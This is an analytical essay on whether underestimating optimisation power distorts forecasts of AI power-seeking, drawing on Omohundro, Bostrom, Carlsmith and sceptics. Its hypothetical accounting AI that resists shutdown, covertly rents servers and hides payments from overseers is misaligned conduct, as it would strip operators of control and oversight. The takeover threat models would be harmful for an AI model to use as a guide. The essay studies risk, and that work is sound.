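# Do people underestimate optimisation power, and does this distort forecasts of instrumental convergence?

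## What optimisation power and instrumental convergence mean

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals (the things they want for their own sake) will tend to share certain subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. It matters in debates about AI because it implies that a system could come into conflict with people over money, computers or an off-switch even if nobody built it to care about them. Many people find this unrealistic. Some AI researchers think this is because people misjudge how much a capable goal-directed system could achieve, and so cannot see why it would pursue these subgoals.

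Suppose a forecaster has to estimate how likely it is that an AI system, asked to keep a company's accounts in order, will try to gain more computing power than the company gave it, or try to prevent its own shutdown. If the forecaster pictures a program that can only fill in the cells of a spreadsheet, the probability is close to zero, because the program has no way to do either. If the forecaster pictures the same modest task being done by a system that writes and runs its own software, opens accounts with cloud providers and sends persuasive emails to the staff, then the system could at least get more computing power. The forecaster then has to consider whether more computing power would help with the accounts, and whether the system would act on that.

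In one such disagreement, which has run for years, the two sides largely have different chess-playing machines in mind. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave in March 2008, predicts that a chess-playing robot will resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself and steal resources, unless its designers take great care. Omohundro meant this to apply to "sufficiently powerful" systems. A reply from a research project at Utrecht University, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), rejects the prediction as impossible by definition. It argues that a chess program has a goal only relative to the space of moves its programmers defined, so more computing power can improve its chess moves but never lead it to act outside the game. The reply is surely right about that kind of program.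 But Omohundro was describing a machine that chooses actions in the world by their effect on its chess, and the reply also raises the case of algorithms with a wider search space.

### Measuring optimisation power

An optimiser is any process that steers outcomes towards those ranked higher by some standard. A search program is an optimiser, and so are natural selection and a planning agent. The best-known attempt to put a number on how strongly such a process steers comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a list of all the possible outcomes and the optimiser's own ranking of them. One then counts the outcomes that are at least as good, by that ranking, as the one the optimiser brought about, and divides by the number of all outcomes. The smaller the share, the narrower the target it hit. Since these shares soon become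 too small to read comfortably, Yudkowsky takes a logarithm:

optimisation power (in bits) = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. An eight-digit lock has 100 million possible codes and only one opens it, so whoever enters that code has hit a target of one in 100 million, or about 26.6 bits. Someone who draws 1,000 outcomes at random from a very large set and keeps the best reaches about 10 bits, because on average about one outcome in 1,000 will be at least as good as the one they keep. Drawing 2,000 adds only one bit, and matching the lock this way would take something like 100 million draws. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) derives a measure of the same form for the resources a decision requires, and shows that it equals the logarithm of the expected number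 of random tries before a hit. Bits are probably easiest to read as a number of random tries, so an outcome worth 20 bits is one that would take about a million tries to equal.

The figure for the lock depends on counting codes. If one counts the states of the door instead, there are two, open and shut, so opening it is worth one bit. If the owner is known to use dates of birth from the past hundred years, there are only about 36,500 possible codes, and the right one is worth roughly 15 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, makes the basis for comparison explicit with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing. Optimisation power then depends on how likely an equally good outcome was by default. This is tidier, but it does not settle which default to use, and a commenter on the review objected that finding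 it "is the entire problem, basically".

People also judge how improbable a solution is against their own baseline. Yudkowsky remarks that a solution which looks obvious to a human won't seem improbable to that human, however hard a chimpanzee would find it, so the human gives a machine little credit for reaching it. Two people with different baselines can therefore watch the same machine and form quite different estimates of its power without either miscalculating.

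The measure also needs a ranking of outcomes, and for most systems nobody can look the ranking up. If someone tosses a coin thirty times and then ranks the resulting sequence above all others, the coin scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky's answer is to infer the ranking from part of the evidence and use it to predict the rest; if assuming goals does not improve the predictions, there is no reason to call the thing an optimiser. Even with the right ranking, the measure uses only the order of the outcomes. The second best of three gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a sequel to the review, looks for a measure that is sensitive to such differences. It lists six formal conditions that a measure ought to meet and proves that anything meeting all six gives expected utility on some choice of scale, so such a measure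 would add little to a concept that economists already had.

The measure's most important limitation for forecasting is that it ignores the time and resources used. One person opens the lock by trying every code for months. Another finds a flaw in the mechanism in an afternoon, and a third reads the code off a note stuck to the wall. All three score 26.6 bits. When Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) set out an earlier version of the measure, a commenter pointed out that exhaustive search will usually rank as the best algorithm if its time and resource use isn't counted. Yudkowsky had suggested in the same post dividing the measure by the resources used, and reserved the word "intelligence" for *efficient* optimisation.

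In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) develop a similar measure for living things. They divide the expected effort of reaching a goal by a random walk by the organism's expected effort, then take the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. For the lock, each try can count as one unit of effort. A guesser who forgets earlier guesses needs 100 million tries on average and someone working down the list needs 50 million, so exhaustive search scores only 0.3. Finding the flaw with effort equal to a hundred tries scores 6. For an amoeba-like cell following a chemical trail and a flatworm regrowing its head, their models give efficiencies from two hundred to a sextillion times that of a random walk. As Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge, the result depends on the comparison, since an unfairly handicapped random walk makes any organism look efficient.

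The note on the wall remains a problem, because reading it takes almost no effort. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve things that were unlikely beforehand. The question is relevant to AI systems too, because one with a bank account and network access may get more done than a cleverer one with neither. A forecaster who considers only cleverness can therefore overestimate or underestimate what a system will achieve.

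Nobody can compute the bits for a company's accounts, let alone for an economy, and Yudkowsky concedes that exact values can't be calculated for the vast majority of real problems. The measure is useful here mainly because it lets us define an underestimate. If a forecaster expects a system to reach an outcome in the best one per cent (6.6 bits) and it reaches one in the best millionth (20 bits), the forecaster has underestimated its optimisation power by about 13 bits. In practice the evidence is cruder, such as which problems a system solved and by what date.

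### Instrumental convergence

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in the proceedings of a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, was the first systematic statement of the idea that capable agents would share subgoals. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", defined as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This definition allows that designers might succeed in removing a drive, so the claim is about what happens if they do not try, or try and fail.

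Once the chess robot is switched off, it plays no more chess, so it ranks any course of action that ends in shutdown near the bottom. That gives it a reason to protect itself, even though nobody programmed it to fear death. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, matter and energy, because they help with almost any goal, including chess. If someone changes its goal from chess to draughts, the future will contain less chess, which is a bad result by its current goal, so it has a reason to keep that goal. Omohundro admitted some exceptions to this last point. A system whose statement of its own goals takes up a lot of memory might benefit from deleting the parts it never expects to use, and a system in a conflict might benefit from visibly adopting retaliation as a goal, to deter its opponent.

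The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and usual wording. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) says, roughly, that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". They include survival, resources, the preservation of one's goals, better technology and improvements to one's own thinking. Such a subgoal is called a convergent instrumental goal. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever the final goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) prove versions of the thesis for idealised agents with randomly drawn goals. Bostrom's and Omohundro's wordings, however, still infer from the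 usefulness of something that the agent will pursue it, and much of the criticism is aimed at that inference.

In Bostrom's version, capability matters in two ways. An agent has to notice that a subgoal would help, which Bostrom expects to become likelier as intelligence rises, and it has to be able to pursue the subgoal without losing more than it gains. Bostrom gives the example of an agent with the modest final goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could still use more resources to keep checking indefinitely that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification. This assumes that acquiring the resources has no relevant downside and that the agent has nothing better to do. Bostrom adds that the effort may often not be worthwhile for agents that can't acquire resources easily, and that the same may be true for agents that face rivals of similar power.

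A forecaster therefore can't tell from the thesis, or from the modesty of a task, whether a system will try to acquire more resources. The system that handles the company's accounts has some reason to want a thousand extra servers for rechecking the ledger. Whether that reason is strong enough to act on depends on the drawbacks of getting the servers, including the risk that someone notices and shuts the system down. Those drawbacks depend on what the system can do.

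Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the survival argument to a line about a chess robot and being turned off. Omohundro says a nine-year-old nephew could understand it and explain it to friends, but also recalls people at lectures standing up, red in the face, to object. Their anger is not much evidence about why they objected. They may have failed to imagine a powerful machine and thought the robot too weak to resist being turned off, or they may have accepted that it could be extremely powerful but denied that its goal extended beyond the chessboard, as the Utrecht reply does.

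### Three claims

The complaint that people do not appreciate how powerful such systems would be runs together three claims:

1. People underestimate what capable goal-directed systems can achieve.
2. This lowers their forecasts that such systems will pursue convergent instrumental goals.
3. Correcting the underestimate would make those forecasts more accurate.

People could underestimate capability without this distorting their forecasts of instrumental convergence. For example, a forecaster might be surprised by every new AI result but doubt that AI systems will seek power because their designers will train the tendency out of them, an exception that Omohundro's definition allows. Learning that the systems are far more capable than they had supposed might not change this person's forecast. A record of failed predictions about AI progress is therefore relevant to whether people underestimate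 capability, but provides very little evidence about how the underestimate affects their forecasts of power-seeking. Testing for that effect would require changing people's estimates of capability and seeing whether their forecasts change as well. Finding that people who expect the most capable systems also expect the most power-seeking would not be enough, because a general unease about AI could produce both opinions.

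Teaching people about capability can also make their forecasts less accurate. In a hypothetical example, a system has an 80% chance of being able to acquire extra computing power without anyone stopping it, and a 10% chance of trying if it is able. The true probability that it is both able and willing is therefore 8%. A forecaster who puts the chance of ability at 20% and the chance of trying at 40% also arrives at 8%, because the two errors cancel. If the forecaster corrects only the error about ability, the forecast rises to 32%, four times the true figure. The same correction would have helped if the forecaster had started with a better estimate of the system's willingness.

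Critics reject the diagnosis for different reasons. Some think intelligence is overrated as a source of power. If they are right, people may well be overestimating what such systems could achieve and should lower their estimates. Others accept any level of capability but say motive matters more, so a forecaster who wants to know whether the accounting system will try to take over the servers should study how its developers trained it.

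## Why people might misjudge a capable optimiser

Anyone who thinks people mostly underestimate AI has to explain why, because if AI were only hard to predict, people would overestimate it about as often. Yudkowsky proposed several explanations, most of them in essays from around 2008. He drew them from thought experiments and from conversations at lectures and conferences, so they are hypotheses about how other people think. Some are much easier to test than others.

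### A scale that ends at Einstein

People normally deal socially only with other people, and Yudkowsky thinks this leads them to picture intelligence as a scale from the village idiot to Einstein. *My Childhood Role Model* proposes a much longer scale, on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end. The two humans are close together because their brains have the same parts and differ, at most, by some minor genetic adjustments. Someone using the shorter scale will place a machine "smarter than any human" just past Einstein and imagine an unusually good physicist. On the longer scale, such a machine could be as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a chimpanzee.

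The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky put this down to a cultural gap, but the objection has some merit, because the distance between two people depends on what the line measures. Einstein and the village idiot are close in brain design but enormously far apart in what they can contribute to physics. Yudkowsky also speaks of thinkers as standing "levels" above one another, and a commenter on another of his essays, *Above-Average AI Scientists*, asked what had happened to the small gap between the village idiot and Einstein. For a forecaster, achievement is surely more useful to measure. This doesn't help the sceptic much, though, because if minor adjustments to a brain can make that much difference to what it achieves, larger changes in design might make more.

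The hypothesis predicts that people who use the everyday scale will expect a long wait between a program matching an ordinary person and beating the best one, because that scale puts the two at opposite ends. One could check this against dated forecasts for games and exams.

The word "intelligence" may also mislead people. In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky reports that many people hear the word and think of book learning, as in a chess grandmaster who can't get a date. They then object that intelligence is no match for a gun, or ask where an AI would get money. Yudkowsky replies that human intelligence produced both guns and money. This is right about the species, but a single brilliant person on the savanna had no prospect of getting a gun, so it is fair to raise both points about a particular AI system with a deadline.

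Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, cite studies in which laypeople associated intelligence with being careful and socially competent, and saw dishonesty and unreliability as evidence against it. They suspect the affect heuristic, or judging a thing by how one feels about it. People like intelligence, so they expect other likeable traits to come with it. Muehlhauser and Helm prefer the term "optimisation power", which doesn't suggest honesty or modesty. If they are right, the word "intelligence" lowers forecasts of power-seeking for a different reason than the usual one, that people underestimate a machine's abilities. Someone could judge those abilities correctly and still expect the machine to behave well because it is clever. Showing this person more impressive machines might even make the forecast less accurate.

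### Plans that nobody has thought of

Most people asked whether the accounting system could get hold of a thousand extra servers will probably try to think how they would do it themselves. If they can't think of a way, they may conclude that it can't be done. Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI describes a general form of this. People can work out separately, in rough terms, how to get to the Moon, wipe out smallpox or build a computer. They can't imagine one trick that does all three, so the power of such a trick seems less real to them, even though the human brain is one.

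*My Childhood Role Model* makes a harsher complaint, that people often don't even ask what they would do in the machine's place. When told of a superintelligence in a box that sees the world through a webcam, they wonder how it would know how to interpret a flat picture. They assume it doesn't know because nobody has told it. To get round this, Yudkowsky wrote *That Alien Message*, in which human civilisation takes the machine's place. Cryptographers, physicists and statisticians work for decades on a sparse stream of data and gradually learn a great deal about the senders' world. Readers find it natural that thousands of Einsteins would try things. The story is good at exposing the assumption that a machine would wait for instructions, but it can't show that the data would really yield so much, since its author decided that they did.

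A failed search for a plan is some evidence that there isn't one, and how much depends on how likely the searcher was to find it. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking it 50% likely that a workable plan exists, searches and finds nothing. If the forecaster would have found an existing plan half the time, the probability should fall to 33%. If they would have found it only one time in twenty, it should fall only to about 49%. People who treat the second kind of search like the first will be too confident that no plan exists.

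Experts can make this mistake too. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy told President Truman the atomic bomb would never go off, and spoke "as an expert in explosives". Leahy's experience was with chemical explosives, so it was a poor guide to whether a nuclear one was possible. The story is weak evidence about experts in general, because people retell it for the expert's error and rarely tell stories about experts who were right, such as those who said a perpetual motion machine would never run.

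Sometimes people would not recognise an optimiser's plan even if they saw it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. This person would understand a scheme to run river water over the walls, but the sketch would mean nothing to them because they lack the facts about gases that explain why the machine works. This can happen even if the system is no cleverer than people, because it may be searching among options that people handle badly. Search programs have often surprised their own designers.

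An optimiser's room to find options that people haven't considered depends on the setting. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because the person can already consider everything that might happen on the board. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only while the player can't reach outside the game, for instance by getting onto the internet and paying a bystander to punch the opponent.

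To test for these errors, experimenters could show forecasters a workable plan and check whether their estimates rise. They would also need to show a second group an equally detailed plan that would fail, because a vivid story can make an event seem likelier even if the story is unsound. If both groups raised their estimates by the same amount, the result would be evidence about persuasion but not about underestimation. Options that nobody has thought of are harder to study, but experimenters could substitute problems that a program has already solved. They would describe the problem, withhold the program's solution, and ask how likely it is that any solution exists. If people do rule out options they wouldn't consider, their estimates should be too low in open-ended settings and about right in a game as simple as noughts and crosses.

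### Search with and without feedback

Measuring optimisation power in random tries makes it easy to imagine that a capable system works by guessing at random. Nobody will open the eight-digit lock by hand in an afternoon if the only way is to enter one code after another.

Suppose, however, that each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit. The thief turns the first wheel until it clicks, which takes at most ten tries, then leaves it there and starts on the second. All eight wheels take at most 8 × 10 = 80 tries, compared with up to 100 million on the silent lock. The click helps this much because a wrong first digit now rules out all ten million codes that begin with it, while a wrong try on the silent lock rules out only one code. Each extra wheel multiplies the maximum number of tries on the silent lock by ten but adds only ten on the clicking lock, so with sixteen wheels the silent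 lock could take ten thousand trillion tries and the clicking lock at most 160. If the thief could tell after each try which of the eight wheels were right, the thief could enter 00000000, then 11111111 and so on, and would need at most ten tries.

Opening the lock counts as the same number of bits of optimisation with or without the clicks. A forecaster who knows only how improbable an outcome is can therefore misjudge the effort needed to reach it by a factor of a million or more.

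Many real tasks give partial feedback. A programmer can run eight tests and see that three pass, and a mathematician can check one lemma before starting the next. Natural selection also gets partial feedback, since a slightly better eye already helps its owner, but it has to wait for generations to pass. In an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky imagines an observer who has watched evolution for aeons and sees early humans on the savanna. The observer concludes that they can't possibly fly across continents for another ten million years, because evolving that ability would take too many generations. Humans got there much sooner because they could test a wing or an engine without waiting for a new generation.

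The example proves less about tasks where feedback is missing, misleading or late. Someone trying to win a vote of a company's board, for instance, gets no equivalent of the lock's click before the vote. Limiting the number of attempts also matters. A lock is much safer if it jams after three wrong codes, and a system that tries to evade shutdown may also get few attempts, because people who notice a clumsy one can switch it off. A capable system could get round some of this by practising on a copy of the lock, but it would need to know enough about the lock to make one. Software is easier to copy in this way than a board's decision-making.

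Critics of AI forecasts have emphasised this difference. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding points out that programs acquired their superhuman skill at Atari games and Go through resource-intensive trial and error with readily available feedback. He doubts that this would bring them much closer to the full range of human abilities. AI systems have since become far more general, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This result may not hold for later models, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

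This is the easiest of the proposed errors to test. Researchers could describe both locks to people and ask how many tries each would take. If people picture search as blind, their estimate for the clicking lock will be much too high. Their estimate for the silent lock may well be too low, because people tend to underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it multiplies by a constant factor (exponential growth bias). That would make them *overrate* a system that does search blindly.

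### Predicting the result without the moves

A forecaster who can't work out a system's plan may still be able to predict that the system will succeed. *Belief in Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, gives the example of a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player trying to guess Kasparov's next move can only pick the move that looks best to them, and would make the same guess for Mr. G. Knowing that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't help the weak player predict individual moves, but it does help them predict that he will win.

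Under the standard Elo formula, a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and the calculation uses no information about moves.

In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky writes that the more a superior opponent's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose. A commenter replied that an opponent who moves at random is just as surprising, but each surprise makes one more confident of winning. The essay also describes a machine that plays each move with the probability Yudkowsky would assign to Kasparov playing it. He would find the machine about as hard to predict as Kasparov, but it would sometimes blunder badly. Being unable to predict a system is therefore no evidence that it is powerful unless one also knows something about what produces its moves.

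*Belief in Intelligence* lists what one has to know to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Its example is a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport. The visitor can't predict the turns but confidently expects to arrive. This is reasonable if the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans well enough to manage it, and knows the city. In chess, all three conditions are easy to establish, because the rules set the goal, thousands of recorded games show how good the player is, and nothing off the board matters. They are much harder to establish for an open-ended task. An AI system's goal is often in dispute, and a record of success at writing software may not carry over to winning people's trust.

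A game can limit how often even a much stronger player wins. When DeepMind's AlphaZero played a hundred games of chess against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, it won 28 and drew 72. A forecaster who was sure that AlphaZero would win any given game would have been wrong most of the time. Vinding describes the result as clear progress but not an enormous leap, and mentions a complaint from one of Stockfish's developers that the match used a year-old version of Stockfish on poor hardware. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says AlphaZero could "crush" Stockfish. The score fits both descriptions, because AlphaZero drew most of the games but lost none.

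The chess example also needs another premise before it can support instrumental convergence. It shows that one can predict where the friend's car will end up without knowing which streets it will take. But a forecast that the accounting system will acquire extra servers is about the route, so it requires that nearly all the good routes to the system's goal include acquiring servers, just as all routes to an airport on an island with one bridge cross that bridge. Some chess predictions meet this requirement. Strong players usually capture more than they lose on the way to a win, so one can expect Kasparov to be ahead in pieces at some stage without knowing which pieces. Bostrom's thesis offers a premise of this kind for resources and survival, but the chess example does not, so people can consistently accept the example and reject the thesis.

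### The view that intelligence is overrated

Even if people make all of these mistakes, their forecasts may not be too low, because they may make other mistakes that push the other way. Most of the proposed errors have a counterpart. Some people may wrongly conclude that no plan exists because they can't think of one, and others may make the same mistake about obstacles. In an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that ignorance of a phenomenon is a fact about one's own state of mind, not about the phenomenon. This applies equally to someone who doesn't know what would stop a superintelligence. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he traces his own picture of the far end of the scale of intelligence to science fiction, where he met the idea of a planet-sized brain at the age of twelve. He admits that arguing from this is a fallacy, though he suspects that reading such books helps people think about the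 future. To find out whether people who overlook plans or people who overlook obstacles are further from the truth, one has to compare their forecasts with what happens.

Critics have their own explanation for why people who think a lot about superintelligence might expect too much of it. The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that builds tools for improving its own tools and keeps the gains to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

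Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying to use computer tools to build better ones. He saw in 1962 that this was possible, and in 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he could have visited the future, because an effective tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

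Yudkowsky answered that the important factor was how strongly a competitor's output feeds back into its ability to produce more, and that this explains why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson did not see why AI systems should have more of this advantage than human teams with tools. Engelbart's computers did none of the inventing, so his case is weak evidence about machines that do. It is better evidence against the common inference that whoever understands a key technology decades before others will end up with a lot of power. A system that could run as many thousands of copies might supply the small insights itself, but its success would then depend partly on the number of copies and the available computing power.

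Vinding thinks the error starts with how writers on AI risk use the word "intelligence". They often define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then talk as if greater cognitive ability were the same thing. Vinding argues that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and there would be no more energy. People might improve their machines more quickly, but many machines already run at 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics permits, which leaves room for a 2.5- to 7-fold improvement. Vinding also notes that computing power has grown exponentially for decades while economic growth has stayed fairly stable or declined slightly.

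This is a good objection to equating cleverness with success, but it is weaker as a limit on what an AI system could do to people. The efficiency of engines doesn't determine who controls them, and a system could gain a great deal of influence over an economy even if that economy wasn't growing.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon found a different ambiguity in 2021, in the standard argument for existential risk from AI. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Another is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think the first is about *general* intelligence, which covers everything humans can do with their minds, and the second is about *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has. They consider a superintelligent Go player that can think of robbing a bank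 to bribe its opponent, and ask why it would be unable to see that killing people is bad and reconsider its goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an agent that wants only to win at Go could consider the thought and would reject it as false, because "bad" for that agent means fewer wins. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, and concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He leaves some questions open in case there are objective moral truths.

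The reply removes the ambiguity but makes the claim true by definition. Häggström says that a high enough level of instrumental intelligence is just what a machine needs to reach its goal, because the term means the ability to reach goals. Vinding could agree and still ask whether any computer program will ever have that much of it. Optimisation power is also measured by results, so a system with a lot of it is effective by definition. Whether a cleverer system will have more of it remains an empirical question.

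Whether people underestimate optimisation power depends partly on limits that thinking can't remove. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and eight years to test on patients. A system that designs it in an afternoon cuts the total from twelve years to eight. The system might also need fewer trials, because fewer of its candidates would fail. But to learn about a side effect that takes five years to appear, it would have to wait or have a very good model of the body.

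Chaos sets another limit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, forecasting ten days further ahead requires measurements about a thousand times more precise, and forecasting twenty days further requires them to be about a million times more precise. Even a much cleverer optimiser therefore couldn't predict such a system much further ahead.

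A capable system also has to contend with other people's plans. A chess player faces one opponent who starts with the same pieces, whereas a system trying to dominate an industry faces competitors, regulators and customers, many with AI systems of their own. Hanson lists conditions that make it easier or harder for one competitor to pull far ahead. He thinks the transitions to farming and industry produced less lopsided results than some earlier transitions mainly because information leaked and others could copy the leaders.

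Believers in superintelligence mostly accept that such limits exist. Nielsen grants that physics, biology and economics would constrain a superintelligence, but still expects it to have abilities that seem almost magical. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* describes an AI that imitates ten trillion unusually smart people, each running at a hundred times human speed, which would be far more capable than humanity without being omniscient. Limits are therefore a reason to lower a forecast only if they can be shown to lie close to what people can already do on a particular task. This is more plausible for long-range weather forecasts than for finding flaws in software.

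Earlier sceptics often doubted what AI could do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They also proposed splitting "intelligence" into capability and power, in a passage quoted by the technologist Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The sceptics' case that Kapoor and colleagues published in November 2026 depends much less on what AI can't do. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will hold back its effects more than limits on its capabilities will. They use "technological determinism" for the belief that superintelligence will overcome such bottlenecks, and attribute it to many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics.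 They don't treat the bottlenecks as fixed, and ask whether simulation and reformed regulation could speed up the testing of new drugs.

Someone who holds this view could admit to having underestimated every AI system so far and still think that most forecasts of AI's effects on society are too high. A testable consequence of the view is that people who expect the most from superintelligence should forecast well in mathematics and programming, where a system can verify its own work, but expect new medicines and reorganised industries much too early. For the accounting system, renting extra servers is one of the easier tasks. It takes a payment and a few minutes, and the main obstacle is that somebody may check the bill.

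## How the chance of success changes the case for seeking resources

If the accounting system rents servers without permission, it may be caught when somebody checks the bill. A forecaster who thinks the system is clumsy will expect the company to catch it, and may conclude that the system would do better to manage with the computers it has. A forecaster who thinks the system could hide the payment has less reason to conclude this. In this example, a low estimate of capability lowers the forecast of power-seeking, which is consistent with the second claim. How far that claim holds in general depends on what a system can get by behaving well and what it loses if an attempt to get more resources fails.

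### A small model

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An agent can either seize some resources or comply with its instructions. Seizing succeeds with probability p. Success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0, so seizing is worth p on average. Complying is worth v, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the agent's final goal. The agent seizes the resources when p is greater than v.

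The forecaster doesn't know the agent's goal and has to allow for many. Suppose v is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Agents seize when v is below p, so the share that seize is p itself. If p is really 0.9, 90% of agents seize, but a forecaster who misjudges p as 0.05 will expect only 5% to do so, even with a perfect understanding of the agents' motives.

The error is even larger for *successful* seizures, because an agent has to try and then succeed. The true share is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, while the forecaster expects 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Shulman (2010) makes the same point in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, arguing that an AI system that is unlikely to win a conflict also has less motive to start one. Forecasters miss this if they multiply the chance that a system is able to do something by a fixed chance that it would try, because more capable systems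 are also more likely to try.

So far the model fully supports the second claim, but mostly because of its assumptions about v and failure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more realistic list of relevant factors in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and in a 2025 essay from a series on the alignment problem. In the essay, he describes an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Whether she should try depends on more than the odds. She may like her job. If she succeeds, she has to leave the country and live under another name, so the money is worth less to her. She may also hate lying and stealing, and she may dread prison.

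The table gives the share of agents in the model that seize resources when failure carries a penalty, or when compliance serves some goals better than others.

| Value of complying (v) | Cost of failing | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0 | 5% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 98% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
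| Anywhere from 0.9 to 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

If an agent would lose as much by failing to seize resources as it would gain by succeeding, the expected value of trying is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 times that gain, where p is its chance of success. No agent tries, then, unless p is above one half. A forecaster who estimates p at 0.05 when it is 0.5 greatly underestimates the agent's capability but still correctly predicts that it won't try. Estimating p at 0.5 when it is 0.9 is a smaller error, but it lowers the expected value of trying from 80% of the gain to zero, so the forecaster wrongly predicts that the agent won't try.

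People can also agree about p and disagree about v. A commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 post expects AI systems of this kind to put a value close to zero on their best harmless option, because their values would hardly overlap with human ones. The third row shows this case. Nearly all the change in the forecast happens at very low p, so a forecaster who already believes in a 10% chance of success has no reason to change the forecast if the system turns out to be more capable. The bottom row would suit a system that gets almost all it wants from doing its job. For that system, raising p from 0.05 to 0.9 would give no reason to change the forecast.

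In the last column the rows are nearly the same. When success is almost certain, how bad failure would be hardly matters, and even agents that are fairly content have something to gain. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI takeover depend heavily on the assumption that success is almost certain, which is often left unstated. Bostrom's paperclip maker has reason to take over the world just to recount its paperclips only because Bostrom imagines that it would give up almost nothing by doing so. Carlsmith also suspects that much of the scepticism about takeover comes from doubting that AI systems will be this capable, and that sceptics who really assumed they would be would become much more worried. This is close to the second claim, but Carlsmith gives no evidence about what sceptics think.

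A more capable agent also tends to have more ways to succeed. Suppose an agent has a strong aversion to lying, and one way of getting the servers has a 10% chance of requiring no lies. If that is its only way, the aversion will probably stop it. If it has twenty such ways, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one requires no lies is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An aversion that looks like a good safeguard in a weak system may therefore do little in a strong one. The chances may well not be independent, though. For example, an aversion to taking anything without permission would rule out all twenty ways. Carlsmith adds that if a system could take over only through a few specific mechanisms, such as hacking data centres or lying to people, fairly imprecise training against those mechanisms might be enough.

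### When complying pays better too

The model so far keeps v fixed while p changes. This is hard to justify, because a system that is good at hiding payments probably has other skills that people will pay for. Matthew Barnett, another commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, gives this as his main reason for worrying less about takeover than most readers of the forum. A capable AI system could try to steal everyone's property, or it could trade within the law, get very rich and buy what it wants. Barnett argues that as stealing becomes easier, its advantage over trading can shrink. A takeover could therefore be easy and still leave the system slightly worse off than trading would.

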